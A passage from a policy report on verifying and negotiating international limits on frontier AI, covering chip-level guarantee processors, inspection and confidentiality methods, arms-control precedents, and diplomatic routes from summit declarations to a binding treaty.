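A more ambitious plan is to attach a second, secure processor to each AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how this "guarantee processor" could provide verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. For example, the processor could report that the chip had taken no part in a training run above the limit. It could also stop the chip from doing prohibited work.

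Neither China nor the United States would trust a processor designed only by the other. They could jointly examine an existing design or develop a new one, with engineers justifying each choice to the other side. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price.

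Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a 95 percent chance if there were 3,000. Sampling is therefore better for detecting violations of limits on very large training runs, which need thousands of chips, than for finding a few altered devices.

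Some of the parts needed to check compliance exist, including open-source security chips, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs are secure enough for rival states. Governments would still need better tamper-proof enclosures, oversight of production, and a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow relatively quickly and that very high assurance is likely "given sufficient time", which is an optimistic but vague forecast.

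A device that can block computing work also gives someone power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any block. A government that still objected could insist on devices that can report on work but not block it.

### How could inspectors avoid learning secrets?

An inspector in an AI data centre may come close to customers' private data, military work and a company's most valuable trade secret, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some technical studies set this problem aside, such as Koopmanschap and Barten's, which assesses whether checks are technically feasible but not whether they would raise legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. Harack and colleagues consider the tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

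Their solution resembles a sealed envelope:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a short code from the data and programs in use. The code does not reveal them, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The developer later sends the encrypted data and programs to a neutral data centre, which both countries have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the code and run tests on it. The inspecting country can keep its tests secret, so that the developer cannot prepare for them.
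4. Only the result leaves the building, which may be no more than a pass or a fail.

Parts of this already work between parties that trust each other. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, using chip features that keep data hidden while a computer processes it. Rival governments would try much harder to break such features, and nobody has built the neutral data centre.

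For now, the methods that protect secrets best are the least ready, so a government that wants checks soon has to accept more exposure than one that can wait. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips. They would also prohibit any group of more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates audits of how exporters vet their customers as relatively established and not invasive, and audits of the computing that cloud companies supply to customers as novel and relatively invasive. The cloud audits would reveal more about what people do with the chips.

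### How far is arms control a model?

Rivals have accepted inspectors even at military sites. For two arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, negotiators worked out the least an inspector needed to see. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but could not move freely around the factory. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

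Compliance is harder to check for AI than for missiles, which inspectors can count and measure. Two identical data centres may be doing completely different work, and one can switch to the other's work by loading a new program. Inspectors who visit can confirm that the chips are there but not what they did last month, so most proposals rely on continuous records.

Most AI data centres belong to private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model because its inspectors visit commercial plants, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes those inspections as an important precedent. The convention lets a host country cover sensitive equipment and log off computers during a surprise "challenge" inspection. But no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so even a strong formal right to inspect may be too confrontational to use.

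The IAEA's experience suggests that inspectors also need outside help. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections. In an AI agreement, smaller countries might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

### Would too much escape the checks?

Sceptics argue that dangerous AI will eventually need too few chips to monitor. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If the computing needed for the same ability falls by two-thirds each year, it will take about 1,200 chips in four years and about 400 in five. If it falls by 90% each year, it will take 1,000 chips in two years. Faster chips would shorten these periods.

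Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips, but they would then have to inspect universities and ordinary businesses, which would make objections about privacy and sovereignty much stronger. Baker and colleagues concede that no system of checks is likely to prevent violations indefinitely. In their view, the checks are meant to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments understand new abilities and can prepare defences before those abilities spread. In the example, the checks would give governments two to four years.

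Checks also don't have to catch everything. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, considered verification effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. That standard is realistic for a cap on the largest training runs, which require huge data centres, but inadequate if a single undetected breach could cause an irreversible disaster. Even in a race between states, there may be little time to respond. If American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes, a check that takes half a year to find a violation comes too late.

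Governments can also limit an agreement to what they can check. In early 1963, as Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never settled the dispute. That August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and left out tests underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

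## How could governments get from declarations to a binding agreement?

Governments would first have to decide to negotiate a binding agreement on frontier AI, which they have not done at any summit or UN meeting since 2023. The most promising next step is probably for willing countries to agree on testing and incident reports, on terms that the United States and China could accept later. Even quick treaties have usually taken two to four years to enter into force after governments decided to negotiate them.

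### What the summits have lacked

Treaty talks usually begin with a negotiating mandate, a decision in which governments choose the subject, set up a negotiating body and often settle whether the result should be binding. The AI summits have never had one. They also have no fixed forum, and each host sets the agenda, which is why the subject changed so much between Bletchley and Paris. Delegates negotiate a new statement each time instead of returning to a draft treaty with the disputed passages in brackets. The summits set only one deadline for a common safety standard, on risk thresholds, and it passed without result. They have no permanent secretariat to prepare drafts and follow up with governments that fall behind.

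In December 2021, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a negotiating body to draft a pandemic treaty. It was open to all members, with WHO staff as its secretariat and a deadline of May 2024. The negotiators had a full draft by early 2023, but they missed the deadline and needed another year. A proper process therefore does not guarantee agreement, but it did let everyone see that the talks were late and what was holding them up.

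A mandate to negotiate a treaty is easier to get than the treaty itself. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on a cybercrime convention, over the objections of the United States and the EU countries, and it adopted the convention five years later. The Assembly could open talks on AI in the same way, even if the United States objected. However, the United States joined the cybercrime talks, and it might not join talks on AI.

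### Do the current talks fill the gap?

The UN now has the closest thing to a fixed forum. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote in August 2025, created an independent scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. The United States later withdrew its support and voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026, but the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2.

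More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an international law blog post. The panel presented a report there that it had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Many delegations wanted some coordination of rules, but *Dialogue as Governance* found very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. It considered commitments on access to the technology more likely.

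The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation explains in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the meeting's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to hold consultations to reach "common understandings on priority areas". The results will go to a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on technology. The co-chairs' mandate falls well short of one for a treaty, and even short of what diplomats had considered. A July 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) provided for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration, which the final version replaced with consultations on common understandings.

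At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November 2026, António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. These would cover much of what a testing treaty needs, but his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said of the proposal three days earlier, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", as Global Issues reports. Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems.

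The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome for Bridgetown. The summit's Call to Action is mainly a request for governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke. His one-year deadline therefore depends on whether the next secretary-general and enough governments want to keep it.

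Britain has set itself a similar date. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency, which ends with a leaders' summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists his four aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check them, and the technology serves the public. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said fuller plans will follow that summit.

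The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can block a text. It also has no permanent secretariat and cannot make treaties. Britain has not announced that the compact would be legally binding.

G20 leaders can still endorse a policy that countries later make law. In October 2021 they backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinational companies, and the EU, Britain, Japan and others began to apply it in 2024. The United States did not adopt it, and in June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from its main rules. A Manchester Compact could similarly lead to laws in many countries that exempt American companies, which include most of the leading AI developers.

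Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva in 2027. None of these summits is tasked with producing a treaty, but governments could use any of them to assign that task.

### How long do treaties take?

Governments signed the first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in March 1985. They had failed to agree on limits for CFCs, so they also passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to organise talks on a protocol, with a signing conference in 1987 if possible. Negotiators did not wait for the convention to enter into force, which happened in September 1988. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 30 months after signing the convention, and it took effect on 1 January 1989.

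By December 2026, 37 months after Bletchley, governments had not begun to negotiate a binding agreement. The comparison with ozone is a little unfair, because officials had been working on the Vienna Convention since 1982 and researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after it was signed. Still, the Bletchley Declaration is a weak equivalent of the Vienna Convention, because it seems to have no counterpart to the resolution that set a target date for an ozone protocol.

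The pandemic treaty has gone more slowly. In January 2025 the United States announced that it was leaving the WHO, and it took no part in the final talks. The other countries adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. Negotiators left their hardest dispute to an annex on how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return, such as vaccines. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

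The annex was due in May 2026, but that month governments extended the deadline by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes one dispute, over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts with manufacturers or only minimum requirements. Talks in September ended without consensus, and a few delegations told Ramakrishnan there was no reason to rush (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November the members repeated their commitment to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they do, countries will be able to sign the agreement almost five and a half years after the mandate.

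Negotiators on AI would face the same temptation with the danger levels for models. They could avoid the WHO's problem by letting the easier duties take effect separately. A duty to report incidents, for example, does not depend on an agreed definition of a dangerous model.

### Four routes

| Route | Who has to agree | What could come soonest | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, then protocols | As many countries as possible | A secretariat, regular meetings and a basic duty to report incidents | Governments never agree on a demanding protocol |
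| Club of willing countries | Only the members | Common tests and incident reports among the members | The main developers' governments stay out |
| United States and China first | Two governments | A duty to tell each other about incidents | Relations break down, or others reject the terms |
| National laws, then mutual recognition | Each legislature, then the regulators | Acceptance of each other's test results | A major country passes no law, or repeals it |

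**A framework convention** is the easiest agreement to sign because it leaves the difficult obligations for later. The ozone treaties are the best example in its favor. The best example against it is climate change, where governments agreed on a convention in 1992 and added binding cuts for rich countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The protocol did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

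The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 parties had ratified it, and together they had to account for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Negotiators could write a similar rule for AI based on computing power, so that members would not have to restrain their own companies while most of the industry carried on. But the United States hosts so much of the world's computing power that it could stop the agreement from taking effect by staying out.

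**A club of willing countries** could move faster. In October 1996, Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed, and the treaty took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

Many countries might join a club on AI. By 20 November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Call for Control, according to Global Issues. Three days later, President Macron said 18 national leaders backed the Paris Call. But a country with hardly any AI models of its own gains little by testing them, whereas giving up landmines makes a country's own fields safer whatever the great powers do.

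The club would therefore need leverage over foreign developers, such as control of access to its markets. According to allAfrica, Macron argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. Members could turn this into a treaty rule that bans the sale in their countries of any covered model that hasn't been independently tested. The rule would work only if enough large markets joined, which in practice means the EU. Members would also have to be willing to go without a popular American model for a while and accept American retaliation. The rule would not cover models that a company uses only internally, unless the club also made market access depend on the company's conduct at home.

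**An agreement between the United States and China** would cover far more of the industry with only two signatures. It could also be negotiated quickly, as the partial nuclear test ban was. American, Soviet and British negotiators completed that treaty in 11 days in July 1963. It took effect that October, and more than 100 countries signed it. The United States and China could turn the incident channel they announced in September 2026 into a duty to notify each other within a fixed time. They could probably draft such an agreement in months.

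Such a deal could still collapse over another dispute, like Taiwan or chip exports. It would also do little for third countries, such as Australia in the Medicare case. Other governments may resent terms they had no part in writing. The superpowers drafted most of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it let them keep their own.

**Matching national laws** can begin without a treaty. Governments pass their own rules and later agree to accept each other's tests, so developers do not have to repeat them in every country. This can be very slow. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019, because regulators first had to confirm that the other side's inspections were good enough. AI testers are at an earlier stage, as the safety institutes' mismatched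 scores showed.

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI for other countries to recognise. California has one, but the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties. California still linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014 without a treaty, and when the first Trump administration sued, a federal court sided with California. A Californian regulator could perhaps accept European safety tests in the same way, though Congress could override the state's law. Such arrangements would not give other countries a right to complain if a legislature later weakened its rules.

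The routes can also support each other. The Center on International Cooperation described coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's processes as proceeding at the same time, and thought they might eventually converge at the UN. A club could open its treaty to any country on equal terms and use whatever incident format the US and China adopt.

### Ratification at home

An American president can sign a treaty, but to ratify it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0 in 1988. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with only 48 senators in favor. It has left many other treaties without a vote for decades.

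Presidents therefore make most international agreements in other ways. These agreements bind the United States just as much under international law. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the 1972 limits on missile launchers and with several trade deals. The president can also act alone, relying on constitutional powers or existing laws. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, which made it easy for President Trump to leave.

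How the United States could join an agreement depends on what the agreement requires. A president could probably agree, without Congress, to share warnings the government already has. Making companies test their models or withdraw dangerous ones would require a law, so Congress would have to act whatever form the agreement took. American law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. That rule might apply to a training cap that covered military AI.

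Ratification is easier in Britain and China. A British government puts a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature decides, and it is very unlikely to defy the leadership.

Governments can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. The GATT, the main world trade agreement of 1947, operated this way for 47 years.

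### Should governments start now?

One objection is that the United States would refuse to take part. A treaty without it would leave out most of the leading AI developers, and the attempt might harden American opposition. But talks that began in 2027 would probably produce a text in 2028 or later, and a new American president takes office in January 2029. American AI policy changed sharply in January 2025 and could change again. The pandemic talks show that other countries can finish a text without the United States, though a pandemic treaty depends less on American participation than an AI treaty would.

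A second worry is that governments would put a weak text into law and then find it hard to improve. The Council of Europe's convention, with its loose rules on companies, shows this risk. The risk would be especially high at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the Dialogue legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the least willing governments will accept. A club has less of this problem. It can also refuse to weaken a clause for any government that has not committed to join, and let a two-thirds majority tighten the rules later.

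The objection best supported by current evidence is that talks delay national laws. Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a British AI law, and his government has no timetable for the law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's human rights committee had asked for comprehensive legislation two months earlier. However, Britain did not pass such a law in the years before the compact either, so the talks may be more of an excuse for the delay than its cause. The EU completed its AI Act while helping to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, so a government can legislate and negotiate at the same time.

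The main argument for starting now is that AI will keep advancing while governments negotiate. Burnham quoted his AI Security Institute's view that AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although the institute was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the world could not wait until the November 2027 summit to act. If a treaty takes three years, a government that expects to need one in 2030 has to start negotiating in 2027, even if it is unsure what the treaty should contain.

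Drafting early also helps if a disaster changes governments' minds. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours for two days. By 26 September governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it took effect a month later. They could move so quickly partly because a text was ready. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before, though nobody had been willing to make them binding until the accident.
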